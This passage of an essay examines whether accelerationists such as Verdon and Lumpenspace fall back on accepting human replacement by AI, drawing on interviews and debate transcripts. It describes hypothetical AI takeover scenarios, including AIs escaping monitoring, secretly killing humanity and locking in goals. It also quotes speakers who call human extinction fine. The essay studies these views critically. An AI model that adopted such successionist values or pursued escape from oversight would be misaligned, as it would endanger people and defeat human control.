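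Neither founder seems to have started from a view about whether AI would be kind. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, Verdon says thinking about where life and intelligence were heading pulled him out of nihilism. He also wanted to cheer up talented friends who had become depressed by reading about AI doom. Bayeslord was troubled by a 2019 paper by Bostrom on how a single dangerous invention might destroy civilisation, and took its remedy to be a world government that watched everybody. The founders were therefore worried about people controlling technology, and had much less to say about its possible effects on humans.

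### The argument from thermodynamics

Their reasoning in the essay goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy are therefore exponentially more likely.
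3. Living things use up free energy, and by copying themselves they use up more, so evolution is a special case of this process.
4. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so the process favours intelligence as well.
5. Companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
6. People should speed the process up and not try to slow it down.

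None of these steps depends on what an intelligent being is made of, so Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They expect consciousness and intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars, and they compare insisting on the human form to believing the sun goes round the Earth.

The physics supports much less than effective accelerationists claim. They base the second step on a theorem about how likely a process is to run forwards rather than backwards. If a process dissipates an amount of energy *D*, the forward version is *e* to the power *D/kT* times as likely as its exact reverse, where *kT* is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. For a process that dissipates ten times *kT*, the ratio is about 22,000. This helps explain why eggs break but don't reassemble themselves, but it can't be used to predict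 which of two different processes will happen. England's own work does compare different outcomes, but their relative likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. A burning forest dissipates energy much faster than a living one, but that doesn't make wildfire inevitable.

Even if physics did favour intelligence, it wouldn't follow that we should help it. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because, he says, it is the will of the universe that her nitrogen and phosphorus nourish younger organisms. He then spends the appointment explaining how nitrogen cycles through soil. Everything he says about nitrogen may be true, but it doesn't justify withholding treatment.

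The founders also argue that we would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks. But those ancestors left descendants, and Panickssery would accept that kind of change. An AI that displaced us would be more like the llamas that took over in her story.

### What the founders promised in 2022

Verdon and bayeslord write in the essay that readers needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but have no experiences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They suppose that any mind becomes conscious once it is large and complex enough.

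Consciousness is one of the conditions that Faggella and Alexander place on a successor. The essay predicts that evolution will make AIs conscious, which would make testing them for it unnecessary, but it gives no evidence for this prediction. In a 2023 discussion of the essay on LessWrong, one reader agreed that consciousness was probably evolution's shortest route to human abilities, but doubted that happiness gave a mind much advantage. If that reader is right, our successors could be conscious and suffer.

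It is also a reassurance about the successors and not about us, since a conscious AI could be as hostile as Alexander's alien fleet.

The passages about markets come closer to a promise to humans, but still fall well short of one. Verdon and bayeslord argue that free markets are better than central planners at finding the "utility" in a new technology, by which they mean its utility to civilisation as a whole. They treat civilisation as a single organism that sends resources to whichever parts are useful to it. While people make up most of the economy, what is useful to civilisation will often be useful to people. If AIs came to make up most of it, resources could go elsewhere by the same principle.

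Effective accelerationists support the case for markets with a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They argue that regulators slow improvement by reducing variety. But fitness in this theorem means success at surviving and reproducing. Applied to AIs, the theorem would mean that a varied population quickly gets better at whatever keeps an AI running. That includes being good to people only as long as people decide which AIs to run.

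The founding essay contains both indifference to biology and optimism about the future, but it doesn't claim that AI will be benevolent toward humans. This matters to anyone who suspects e/acc of retreating to successionism, because in 2022 Verdon hadn't yet made the claim he would have had to retreat from.

### Does Verdon accept human extinction?

*Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Verdon was Beff Jezos. Zvi Mowshowitz condemned the magazine for exposing him, but also said that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks are likely to kill everyone, and believes this would be good. Yudkowsky saw little to debate with Verdon, since they seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes but disagreed about whether the outcome was terrible. Mowshowitz limited his claim to Verdon, e/acc's founder, because surveys suggested that perhaps only 15 percent of the movement's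 supporters shared the position.

Other people on LessWrong thought this was a smear. One defender, whose remarks a friend posted there, called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy. According to this defender, Verdon doesn't expect AI to exterminate us, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less and because market forces would prevent such an enormous economic loss. But if an asteroid killed us, or we stopped having enough children, he would be glad that conscious AIs survived. Lavazza and Vilaça, who think humanity has absolute value, would be glad too.

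The defender's other points are weaker. Killing eight billion conscious humans wouldn't leave less consciousness in the world if it made room for trillions of conscious AIs. It also wouldn't be an economic loss if the AIs could do all our work and trade with each other. These arguments may well explain why Verdon thinks extermination is unlikely, but they don't show that he would mind it.

Both sides can be mostly right, because Mowshowitz was mainly describing Verdon's values and the defender was mainly describing Verdon's predictions. They contradict each other only about whether Verdon thinks extinction is probable, and his later interviews support the defender on that point.

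A sentence from the same exchange, almost certainly Yudkowsky's, sets out what an accelerationist could say to show that the disagreement really was about predictions. The speaker would have to affirm all of the following:

- AIs built to almost any design will "care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves" and will experience the universe with wonder.
- Humanity's descendants will raise to equality with themselves every human who asks for it and nobody who doesn't, and will forbid slavery and anything worse.
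- This is a fact about the world that anyone could come to know, and not an article of faith.
- If the speaker became convinced that it was false, they would "back off and not destroy all humane life".

The last item is clever because people have to say, before any argument begins, what they would do if they lost it. Those who affirm the whole sentence have ruled out successionism as a fallback, while anyone who affirms all but the ending has admitted that their support for AI never depended on its being kind.

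Verdon does not appear to have answered. His silence is weak evidence about his views, since he had just lost his anonymity and had many other people to reply to. One LessWrong reader accepted the challenge, saying that apart from caveats about trauma in society and existing power structures, this was "pretty much what I actually believe". The reader's reason was that the orthogonality thesis is a poor way to think about minds.

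Another reader responded with a thought experiment that assumes every superintelligence has good values. Someone puts one in a simulation and keeps asking it to predict what an AI that wanted only paperclips would do next. They wipe its memory after each answer, and a machine outside the simulation carries the answer out. The whole system then behaves like a brilliant paperclip maximiser, although the only mind in it is good. This shows that a dangerous system is possible even if intelligence makes minds moral. It gives little indication of how likely such a system is, because nobody would build this one by accident.

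### Verdon's later statements

After *Forbes* named him, Verdon wrote that he had started the account to spread hope and optimism. Later that month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. "We may dilute ourselves," Verdon said, since many workers might be AIs, but he thought humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines. He also spoke of a responsibility to the larger number of future humans that a growing civilisation could support.

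Fridman then asked Verdon about Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon accepted that AIs are evolving but said that people select them by running the ones they find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also argued that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. Customers would then refuse to buy unreliable AIs, and the market would select those that are safe and do what we want.

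This is the closest Verdon comes to the benevolence claim, but he expects AI to be good to us because customers will choose AI that is, and says nothing about intelligence making it kind. His argument is reasonable for ordinary products, since a company whose chatbot wrecks people's accounts will lose customers and lawsuits. But liability can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue. Breeders also kept control of their dogs and could get rid of the ones that bit. An AI's good behaviour might last only while it needed us, as might the cooperation that Sutton hopes for.

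Fridman gave Verdon several openings to say that human extinction wouldn't matter, and Verdon took none of them. When Fridman imagined an AI that gained control of everything and decided humans were dispensable, Verdon replied that such central control is inefficient, because one mind at the top can't take in enough information, just as a chief executive couldn't manage 10,000 people who all reported directly to him. He was defending a prediction about whether AI would gain such control, although this was an obvious time to turn to successionism if it was his fallback.

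He refused to give a probability that AI would kill all or most humans. He said that society is too chaotic to forecast and that evolution has biased us toward imagining frightening futures. Both points have some merit, but chaos also makes reassuring forecasts unreliable, including his own about what markets will select.

Verdon's tone online remained grander. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, which introduces an interview from late 2024, quotes a post in which Beff Jezos tells rival AI builders that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In 2026 Verdon explained that he had invented Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". He said that the algorithm rewarded extremes and most people around him feared AI, so he took the opposite extreme, even where his own opinion might lie somewhere in between. This makes his posts hard to use as evidence of his beliefs,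 though critics have used them that way. The explanation is also convenient for him. In *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, written after Verdon debated the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, Mowshowitz had already complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones.

The explanation comes from Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu recorded with Jezos in Berkeley, probably in June 2026. It is the fullest record of how Jezos responds when asked directly about humans disappearing. Hsu asked what he would say to someone who is attached to "this ape body" and thinks nothing could make up for the loss of humans, however much better their successors were.

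Verdon told Hsu that evolution gives everyone a wish to see their own genes and ideas survive, and that he understood that feeling. But he thought people should view the contest from outside. He wanted a morality that didn't depend on what a being was made of, and he wanted to align human culture with the survival of machines as well as align machines with humans.

When Verdon returned to the subject, he described several paths. Humans who stayed as they are would gradually become less fit and die out. Others could change their biology quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines. There would also be purely synthetic beings. He expected all of this to happen, whatever anyone wanted, and said he was "at peace with all these paths". When Hsu raised the objection again, Verdon answered that the choice was to "accelerate or die".

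I read this as acceptance that unmodified humans will probably disappear, combined with a hope that many people will become something else. That is a weaker claim than saying it would be fine for AI to kill us. Verdon told Manifold that he was trying to avoid a war between people and machines and hoped for a symbiosis. He would upload himself if he could, and he looks forward to AI giving people longer and healthier lives. He also argued that an advanced civilisation could deflect an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant one, which suggests that human deaths matter to him at least somewhat.

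By his official measure of value, though, human extinction could be a negligible loss. He said that the "ultimate good" is civilisation's total intelligence, which he calculates as the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets per watt. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion people think with 160 billion watts. Hsu had imagined a civilisation that captured half of the sun's output, about 190 trillion trillion watts. If it used all of that for thinking, as efficiently as brains do, humans would supply less than one part in a quadrillion of its total intelligence.

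Verdon doesn't apply the measure consistently. He told Hsu that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics, and that pain is only a noisy signal that one's survival is at risk. Yet in the same interview he asked people not to cause unnecessary suffering on the way to the future, and said he would rather die than live under a totalitarian government with a superintelligent AI. I suspect the last two remarks reflect what he cares about better than a measure in watts does.

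In the Manifold interview, Verdon begins by saying that AI will raise everyone's quality of life and ends at peace with the possibility, raised by his interviewer, Hsu, that humans will disappear. His opening claim was about how useful AI would be, and Hsu was asking what human survival is worth. Neither addressed whether AI would be kind to humans, so the exchange looks like a shift only out of context. The 2022 essay had already put intelligence ahead of biology. Over the four years, he added reassurances for humans to a view that started without them, whereas a fallback would require the reverse order. He does report changing his mind about control. He used to want no central authority and now thinks some balance is necessary, though he opposes every AI regulation currently proposed.

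### Andreessen and Land

Verdon's supporters may not share his view of biology. A contributor to the discussion *what is up with e acc* describes most of them as people who like new technology and compare banning AI to banning penicillin. By this account, they think a rogue AI is so unlikely that they expect AI to save far more lives than it takes. Another contributor replies that many accelerationists, apparently including Verdon, talk openly of AI as humanity's successor.

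Andreessen supports acceleration because he thinks growth improves human welfare. In the 2023 conversation with Verdon and bayeslord, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists of the left and right want to speed society up until something breaks, but he wants more growth because he thinks stagnation since the 1970s has held back human welfare and made politics vicious. Mother Jones quotes his view that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic".

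In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything, and that people build, own and control it, so it is a category error to think it might decide to kill us. Brad Carson made the same tool argument to Faggella's guests in New York. It differs from the claim that AI will be benevolent, because a tool can be neither kind nor cruel. The argument also overlooks that a program can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program will take your queen if that helps it win, and a much more capable program could pursue a goal just as single-mindedly outside the game.

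Andreessen would find it hard to fall back on successionism if a critic convinced him that AI could escape our control, because he would have to argue that something he had compared to a toaster deserved to succeed humans. Verdon can accept AI successors more easily because he thinks advanced minds will be conscious. Another speaker in the diyhpl.us transcript went further, citing the physicist David Deutsch's view that human-level AIs would be moral beings and suggesting that it might be wrong to imprison or enslave them. The accelerationists in that conversation agreed that nobody should slow AI down, but they did not share a view of what AI was.

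The philosopher Nick Land supplied some of e/acc's ideas decades earlier, but without its cheerfulness. Ecstatic Integration traces accelerationism to Land and others at Warwick University in the 1990s, and calls it a nihilist version of Californian transhumanism. Verdon and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in that sense.

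Land never told people that AI would be good to them. In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he compared the situation to a brake failure, because societies need time to make decisions and events now move too quickly. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes Yuxi Lin's summary of the outlook, in which technology moves toward ever more upgraded versions of itself while humans become "extinct or irrelevant". The same article attributes to Land a wish to annihilate consciousness and replace it with machines. Verdon promised that the zombies would lose, so if the article is right, Land differs sharply from him.

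Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, though rejecting it usually makes people more hopeful. In a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, he argued that a mind which uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that serves any other goal. Minds would then converge on the aim of getting smarter, and looking after humans would distract them from it. Verdon accepts much of this picture of competition, but he expects people to do well by joining in, whereas in Land's version joining in doesn't save them.

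## How the argument moves in live debates

A transcript is the best evidence of a shift because it preserves the order of claims, objections and replies. The witnesses to Page's argument with Musk disagree about that order, and an essay rarely shows which objections its author had already heard. Readers can also check later accounts of a debate against its transcript. After debating the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy in 2024, Guillaume Verdon claimed that Leahy had called for violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, points out that Leahy was talking about society's need to limit competition, and reads the remark as an ordinary description of the state's monopoly on force.

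Even a perfect transcript needs careful reading, because the questioner largely decides which subjects come up and when. If a host asks about extinction first, the guest may never get the chance to promise that AI will be kind. Guests also improvise. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, writes in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (Shapira, 2024) that most people he debates have only a few beliefs about the subject and are considering some of his questions for the first time.

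### Lumpenspace and Shapira, step by step

In 2026 Shapira debated an accelerationist known online as Lumpenspace, who studied mathematics and linguistics, worked in finance and ran a temporary AI research lab in San Francisco. Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* includes a timestamped transcript. Lumpenspace doesn't consider himself a follower of Verdon, and said he cares about intelligence and evolution but not much about thermodynamics.

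The episode opens with a montage in which Shapira asks whether intelligence bends toward morality and Lumpenspace says no. In the full conversation, this exchange comes after they have discussed whether humans would survive and whether that mattered.

Shapira put the chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050 at about 50 percent and asked his guest for his own estimate. Lumpenspace put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it at close to zero, but said the chance of a universe with no biological humans might be close to 30 percent (05:08). He was already distinguishing the disappearance of humans from a catastrophe. He preferred to say that AI would "supersede" humans, not eliminate them, and expected this within about two generations. When Shapira asked for a year, Lumpenspace said he hoped it wouldn't be too late, which sounds more like wanting replacement than not minding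 it.

Shapira then asked Lumpenspace whether he saw this as "generally kind of fine and good" (06:09). Lumpenspace said yes, because monkeys share very few of the things he values about humanity. Neither had yet mentioned whether AI would be kind.

Shapira said he was open to a worthy successor and could imagine one descended from uploaded humans. But he thought people who accept successors in principle end up endorsing whatever takes over, even if it has no more value than a cancer. Lumpenspace replied that he didn't believe in the orthogonality thesis (07:24). He thought minds want more intelligence as they become more intelligent, and he pointed to the progression from ants to mice, cats and people. He also argued that a mind that pursued anything else would lose to one that pursued intelligence.

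This is the reverse of a fallback, because Lumpenspace accepted replacement first and then made a prediction about AI to answer an objection about the replacement's quality.

Shapira took the prediction to mean that intelligence tends toward morality. Lumpenspace rejected that interpretation, saying no seven times in a row (08:44). He said he didn't know what kind of morality a superintelligence would have, only that its goals wouldn't be boring. He added that it might fill the universe with things that look horrible to us but that a higher intelligence would be able to understand.

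Eighty-four seconds later, Shapira asked whether it would be fine for an AI to kill all humans gruesomely, so long as it was following some interesting morality of its own. Lumpenspace answered that "morality and intelligence go together" (10:08). This seems to contradict his earlier statement, but he was probably using "morality" in two ways. At 08:44 he was denying that AI will share our morality. At 10:08 he seems to have meant that smarter creatures develop richer moralities, since he went on to describe the goals of our evolutionary ancestors as brutal and simple. A rich morality would not protect humans if it had no place for them, though a listener could easily find the second statement reassuring.

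Shapira asked again whether Lumpenspace thought the outcome would be fine even though we would judge it bad today. "Yeah. I do think it's fine," he answered (11:01). He probably accepted the killing too, but Shapira had asked several questions at once, including whether AI's goals would be interesting and whether our moral standards should count. Asking about the killing separately would have been better.

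### From "moral" to "not boring"

Lumpenspace defended his view by asking whether Shapira would have been happy if Cro-Magnons had "aligned" us with their values. An *Australopithecus*, he said, would have been terrified by a modern city, but we are glad that none of them held us back. The comparison shows that a creature's horror at the future doesn't prove the future is bad. But we are judging an outcome that favoured us, and a civilisation of paperclip makers would also be glad that nobody had stopped it. Cro-Magnons are also a poor example because they belonged to our own species.

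Shapira answered that morality can change a lot and still stay connected to what came before. He guessed that at least 20 percent of all the humans who ever lived would approve of modern life overall if it were fully described to them, even while disapproving of something like gay marriage. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified, and that much earlier creatures would be even more horrified. He added that if a superintelligence will be as far above us as we are above rats, as Shapira estimated, we shouldn't compare ourselves with ancient humans, who were about as clever as we are.

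Shapira replied that humans have crossed a threshold, because we can ask what the world will be like in a hundred years and a rat can't. Lumpenspace joked that it was "an incredible coincidence" that the threshold lies just below us. That is a real weakness in arguments that place humans at the top of a scale, but it doesn't help Lumpenspace's case much, because if we can't understand a superintelligence's values, we are in a poor position to know that they will be good.

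He still made confident predictions about them. He expected far more value than exists now, of a type we can't understand (19:10). Shapira asked whether he would see much value in a universe filled with tiny paperclips. He said of course not, but that no mind able to overcome humans would do that, because it's boring (19:54). He is therefore a conditional successionist. He wouldn't accept just any successor, but he is so sure a superintelligence will meet his condition that the condition seldom affects his view.

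Shapira asked where boredom would come from in a program that nobody had programmed to be bored. Lumpenspace said that such a program, superhuman but able only to pursue one fixed goal, "will not exist" (22:58). He argued that a mind can't have godlike abilities and the goals of an insect. Shapira offered the example of Jiro Ono, a sushi chef who seems very intelligent and just wants to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace answered that nobody would expect the mathematician John von Neumann to aim at being the world's best sudoku player. Shapira conceded that there is some correlation between intelligence and ambition in humans. But this is weak evidence about machines, because humans have similar brains and upbringings and machines may not share either.

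The clearest sign that Lumpenspace wasn't offering humans any protection came in a long argument about nanobots, microscopic machines that in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios secretly kill everyone at once. Lumpenspace thought physics ruled this out. The machines would need energy to travel and some way to receive instructions, and a billion of them would use up the radio spectrum many times over. Shapira repeatedly took these objections as reasons to expect humans to survive. Asked whether he thought chaos would protect our species, Lumpenspace said, "No, I don't. Who said that?" (40:15). A few minutes later he added that humanity could die in other ways (43:36).

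Lumpenspace made one retreat, near the end. He had said that a superintelligence with a boring goal would not exist, but now he said that one could exist and that AIs seeking intelligence would out-compete it (49:36). Shapira replied that it might still win, because an AI whose only goal was to copy itself could seek intelligence as a means, stop when it had enough to defeat its rivals, and then fill its territory with stupid copies. Lumpenspace agreed that the question was whether an AI with a stupid goal could lock in that goal before a more reflective system overtook it. He pointed out that four or five AI labs are progressing at about the same pace, so there may be no single winner.

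The change from "will not exist" to "will lose" matters to his acceptance of replacement, because a boring AI that can exist might win, and he had said that a universe of paperclips would have no value. He didn't revise his near-zero estimate or say what he would want if lock-in proved likely. When Shapira asked what would change his mind, he answered that Shapira was the one who was "socially stuck".

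Under the three-part test, this debate contains no shift. Lumpenspace never said that AI would treat humans well, and he accepted their replacement before Shapira challenged him. He did change the kind of value he trusted AI to have. He first promised that the universe wouldn't be empty of value, then spoke of goals that weren't boring and a morality different from ours, and finally said that competition would favour minds that seek intelligence. Humans could die out even if all of these claims were true.

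### Verdon against Leahy

Verdon's debate with Leahy ran for about three hours. According to the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), they began with whether society should ban any technology, then discussed leaded petrol, dangerous aliens and the difference between growth and value. They reached the chapter called "AI discussion" only after an hour. Leahy mostly challenged the claim that more growth and less control are good for civilisation, not a claim that AI would be kind.

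Mowshowitz describes two Verdons in the debate. One made reasonable claims and briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake. The other went much further, and sometimes introduced a modest version of his view with words like "all we are saying is" within a few minutes of making a far stronger claim. Both debaters often used the phrase "bait and switch".

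If Verdon shifted under pressure, he shifted toward ordinary human values. A fallback would have been the opposite shift, from promising that people would do well to saying that they didn't matter. But Mowshowitz is a critic of Verdon, and his summary is much weaker evidence than the exchange itself. Verdon may have said something about human survival that a reader looking for a shift would have noted but Mowshowitz didn't.

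Mowshowitz also describes a third, abusive Verdon persona, which appears on Twitter but did not appear in the debate. People often behave better when they have to talk to each other for three hours, so a transcript could overstate a debater's attachment to humanity. Verdon's online posts could understate his, since he later said that his online character took positions more extreme than his own.

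Shapira had debated Verdon and his co-author bayeslord, along with other accelerationists, in September 2023, three months before *Forbes* revealed Verdon's name. Doom Debates (2025) released the recording more than two years later. According to the show notes, the accelerationists thought superintelligence was unlikely to disempower humanity because that would be an exception to the rule that speeding up technology is always the best bet. This is an opponent's slightly mocking wording, but it suggests that they were extrapolating from the history of technology. Someone can be optimistic on those grounds without believing that intelligence leads to kindness.

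### Hanson, Bach and Hotz

The economist Robin Hanson is a good test of whether people use successionism as a fallback, because he could have fallen back on it. In the debate with Lumpenspace, Shapira called Hanson the champion of the view that replacement is fine because AIs are our descendants. Shapira had debated Hanson in 2024 and published highlights covering about 30 percent of the two-hour debate.

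Hanson put the chance of doom below 1 percent. He reached this by listing seven things that would all have to happen:

1. A weak AI rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its abilities cover many fields.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its creators.
6. Its values have drifted away from theirs.
7. No other AI notices its grab for power and opposes it.

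If each of the seven items has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is one in 128, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they aren't independent, because an AI that had improved itself a thousandfold and had goals of its own would probably have got past its monitors too. Without independence, the total can be much higher. For example, if the first item has a 50 percent chance and each of the others has an 80 percent chance given those before it, the total is about 13 percent.

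When Shapira pressed Hanson on what would protect humans from much smarter AIs, Hanson pointed to institutions. He said competition already restrains companies, which he considers superintelligent compared with any one of us. He added that travellers ask whether the law is reliable, not whether the locals share their values. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, and Hanson agreed that laws can change suddenly. He then argued that humans should share legal, financial and political systems with AIs rather than build separate ones for them, so that AIs would be more likely to feel ties to us and less likely to kill us.

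Hanson had an obvious chance here to say that it wouldn't matter if our descendants replaced us, but he kept looking for ways to make humans safer. His hope that AIs might feel ties to us was also based on their sharing our institutions, not on their intelligence. Shapira chose the highlights, but he was looking for the point their disagreement depended on, so if Hanson had suddenly accepted extinction, Shapira would have had good reason to include it.

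The record of two other well-known debates is thinner. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* summarises an argument between Leahy and Bach, a cognitive scientist. Bach thought humans and AI could live together harmoniously if they developed a shared purpose and had reasons to cooperate. His hope for coexistence depended on that shared purpose, not on great intelligence. He considered global control of AI unrealistic, and doubted that anyone could write down "human values" for a machine, because individuals choose their own. He was uncertain which future was likely.

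The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky in August 2023. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), Hotz thought a sudden leap in AI's abilities was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and he expected superintelligence only after his lifetime. He also thought people could align AI systems and cooperate with them. Yudkowsky answered that even a slow advance could end in extinction if the gap between humans and machines grew large enough. They disagreed about speed and control, and Hotz had not claimed that AI would be kind to humans, so he had no such claim to abandon.

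| Debate | Evidence | Initial reason for confidence | Reply when challenged | Shift to successionism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumpenspace and Shapira, 2026 | Full transcript | The universe will still contain value | AI's goals won't be boring | No; he accepted replacement first |
| Hanson and Shapira, 2024 | Transcribed highlights | Disaster needs seven unlikely events | Competition, law and shared institutions | No |
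| Verdon and Leahy, 2024 | Critic's commentary, chapter list | Growth and competition are good | Growth isn't all he values | Not established |
| Bach and Leahy | Summary | Coexistence is possible | A shared purpose is needed | Not established |
| Hotz and Yudkowsky, 2023 | Summary | No sudden leap in abilities | People can align AI and cooperate with it | Not established |

Only the debates with Lumpenspace and Hanson include enough of the participants' own words to judge whether a shift occurred, and two debates are too few to estimate how common shifts are. Even if shifts occurred in 78 percent of such debates, there would be about a 5 percent chance that two chosen at random both lacked one. These two also weren't chosen at random, and people who agree to debate on a podcast about doom have usually defended their views before, so they are less likely to lack an answer.

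Nobody in the table started from the claim that a superintelligence would be kind because it was intelligent. Ben Goertzel came much closer. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, he said it could well be that a superintelligence will very probably "converge on this sort of beneficial, compassionate value system", even if it starts off nasty. But Torres counts Goertzel among the people who don't think it matters whether humans survive. If Goertzel expressed that view after someone challenged his claim about benevolence, the transcript would appear to show a perfect shift to successionism, but readers who knew his other work would recognise a view he already held.

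Live debate may also be a poor place to see people change their minds. The chapter of *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* in which Shapira discusses his experience as a host is titled "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)". Conceding a point in public is embarrassing, and someone who begins to doubt an argument during a debate may need weeks to work out what they now think.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

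Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction, over several years and largely in writing. As a teenager he began publishing an essay, "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), in which he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He told readers who didn't want machines to replace humanity that this was tough luck, because superintelligence was the natural course of existence, though he hoped that people then alive would become superintelligent themselves. Critics often quote a line attributed to him from this period, that if it came down to us or them, he was with them.

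In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described his earlier reasoning in a series of autobiographical essays, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "That Tiny Note of Discord". He had believed that any superintelligence would understand what was right better than we do and would automatically do it. He had also tried to prove that building one was the right thing to do. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than another, so we can ignore that possibility. If life does have meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. He concluded that we lose nothing by building one in either case.

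He realized that this proof assumed its conclusion, because a mind can know what is right without being motivated to do it. By 2001 he was writing about how to design an AI to be friendly, which would have been unnecessary if intelligence alone made an AI friendly. He later told people to treat his writings from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

The young Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence would be benevolent toward humans, and he was also willing to let any superintelligence replace us. When the benevolence claim failed, he gave up that willingness rather than fall back on successionism, because he had accepted replacement only on the assumption that a superintelligence would do what was right.

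His values seem to have changed less than his predictions. He still accepts replacement in principle, under the demanding conditions Torres quotes, but he no longer expects a superintelligence to meet them unless someone works out how to make it.

The 2008 essays are a memoir with a lesson about how clever people fool themselves, so their author may have made his old reasoning tidier than it was. The 1996 essay doesn't have that problem, and it shows that his enthusiasm for superintelligence and his lack of attachment to the human species were real.

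### Three explanations of a shift

If a fuller collection of transcripts did contain people who promised that AI would be kind to humans and then, after an objection, said that human survival didn't matter, there would be at least three ways to explain the change.

People who accept replacement by AI might do so because they trust a superintelligence to do what is right, which gives them a reason to accept whatever it does. In that case, they should stop accepting replacement, as Yudkowsky did, once a critic convinces them that the AI wouldn't care about morality. His case is the best available evidence that acceptance can rest on this reasoning.

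They might instead be seeking relief from an unpleasant thought, as Jan Kulveit proposes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Kulveit starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. He suggests that conflicts between a person's own beliefs create a similar strain, and that ideas spread partly because they remove it.

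Kulveit lists four sources of strain besides the builders' wish to think well of themselves:

- Even if all goes well, it is sad to think of human skill and achievement becoming obsolete.
- The thought of a future without any value is dreadful.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Technology has improved life for centuries, which makes it hard to believe that this technology won't.

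Successionism relieves all of these strains by presenting the end of humanity as a stage of progress. Culture already contains most of its parts, such as contempt for humans as "apes", the comparison of AIs to children, and talk of inevitability. Kulveit expects the strain to be greatest for people who work close to advanced AI, and to grow as its arrival approaches.

Lumpenspace's remarks contain some of these parts, since he set aside what we share with monkeys and expected AI to supersede us. But they aren't evidence that he was relieving any strain, because someone who had reached the same view through calm reasoning would say the same things. Kulveit's theory also has trouble explaining why a particular person chooses successionism, since believing that AI will be kind would remove the same strain. The theory would help explain successionism as a fallback if people turned to it because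 they had lost that belief.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that people find the abstract theory confusing without an example, but accepted that several examples would have been better. Another commenter defended the essay, saying that people in the industry who want to replace humanity are dangerous and that it is useful to know how someone comes to want this. Both commenters have a point. Kulveit says he isn't trying to refute successionism in the main part of the essay, and explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show that it is false, but it does give the person who holds the belief a reason to examine it more carefully.

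The third explanation is that questioning brings out a view the person already held. It fits Lumpenspace best, because he accepted replacement as soon as Shapira asked about it, with a reason ready, and before he had lost any argument. It also fits Sutton, who told people not to resist succession two years before a journalist asked him about extermination. This explanation should be the default when someone has an earlier record of similar views. Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether someone was hiding a view or made it up on the spot. Shapira's remark about his guests suggests that making one up may be common.

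These explanations can be true of the same person at different times. Lumpenspace may have adopted successionism years ago because it was comforting, found arguments for it later, and merely reported it to Shapira in 2026. Readers can't tell from a transcript of that conversation why Lumpenspace first adopted the view.

A debate host could test whether guests use successionism as a fallback by varying the order of the questions. The host could ask half the guests, chosen at random, whether it would matter if humans died out, before discussing what AI will be like. The other half would hear the question only after a challenge to their optimism about AI. If both groups accepted extinction equally often, the challenge would only be revealing a view that guests already held. If acceptance were much more common after the challenge, the host could then describe an AI that was intelligent but cared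 about nothing worthwhile. Guests whose argument depended on the AI having good values should reject that successor, while guests who wanted comfort might insist that such an AI could never exist.

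## How common the view is: counts, surveys and experiments

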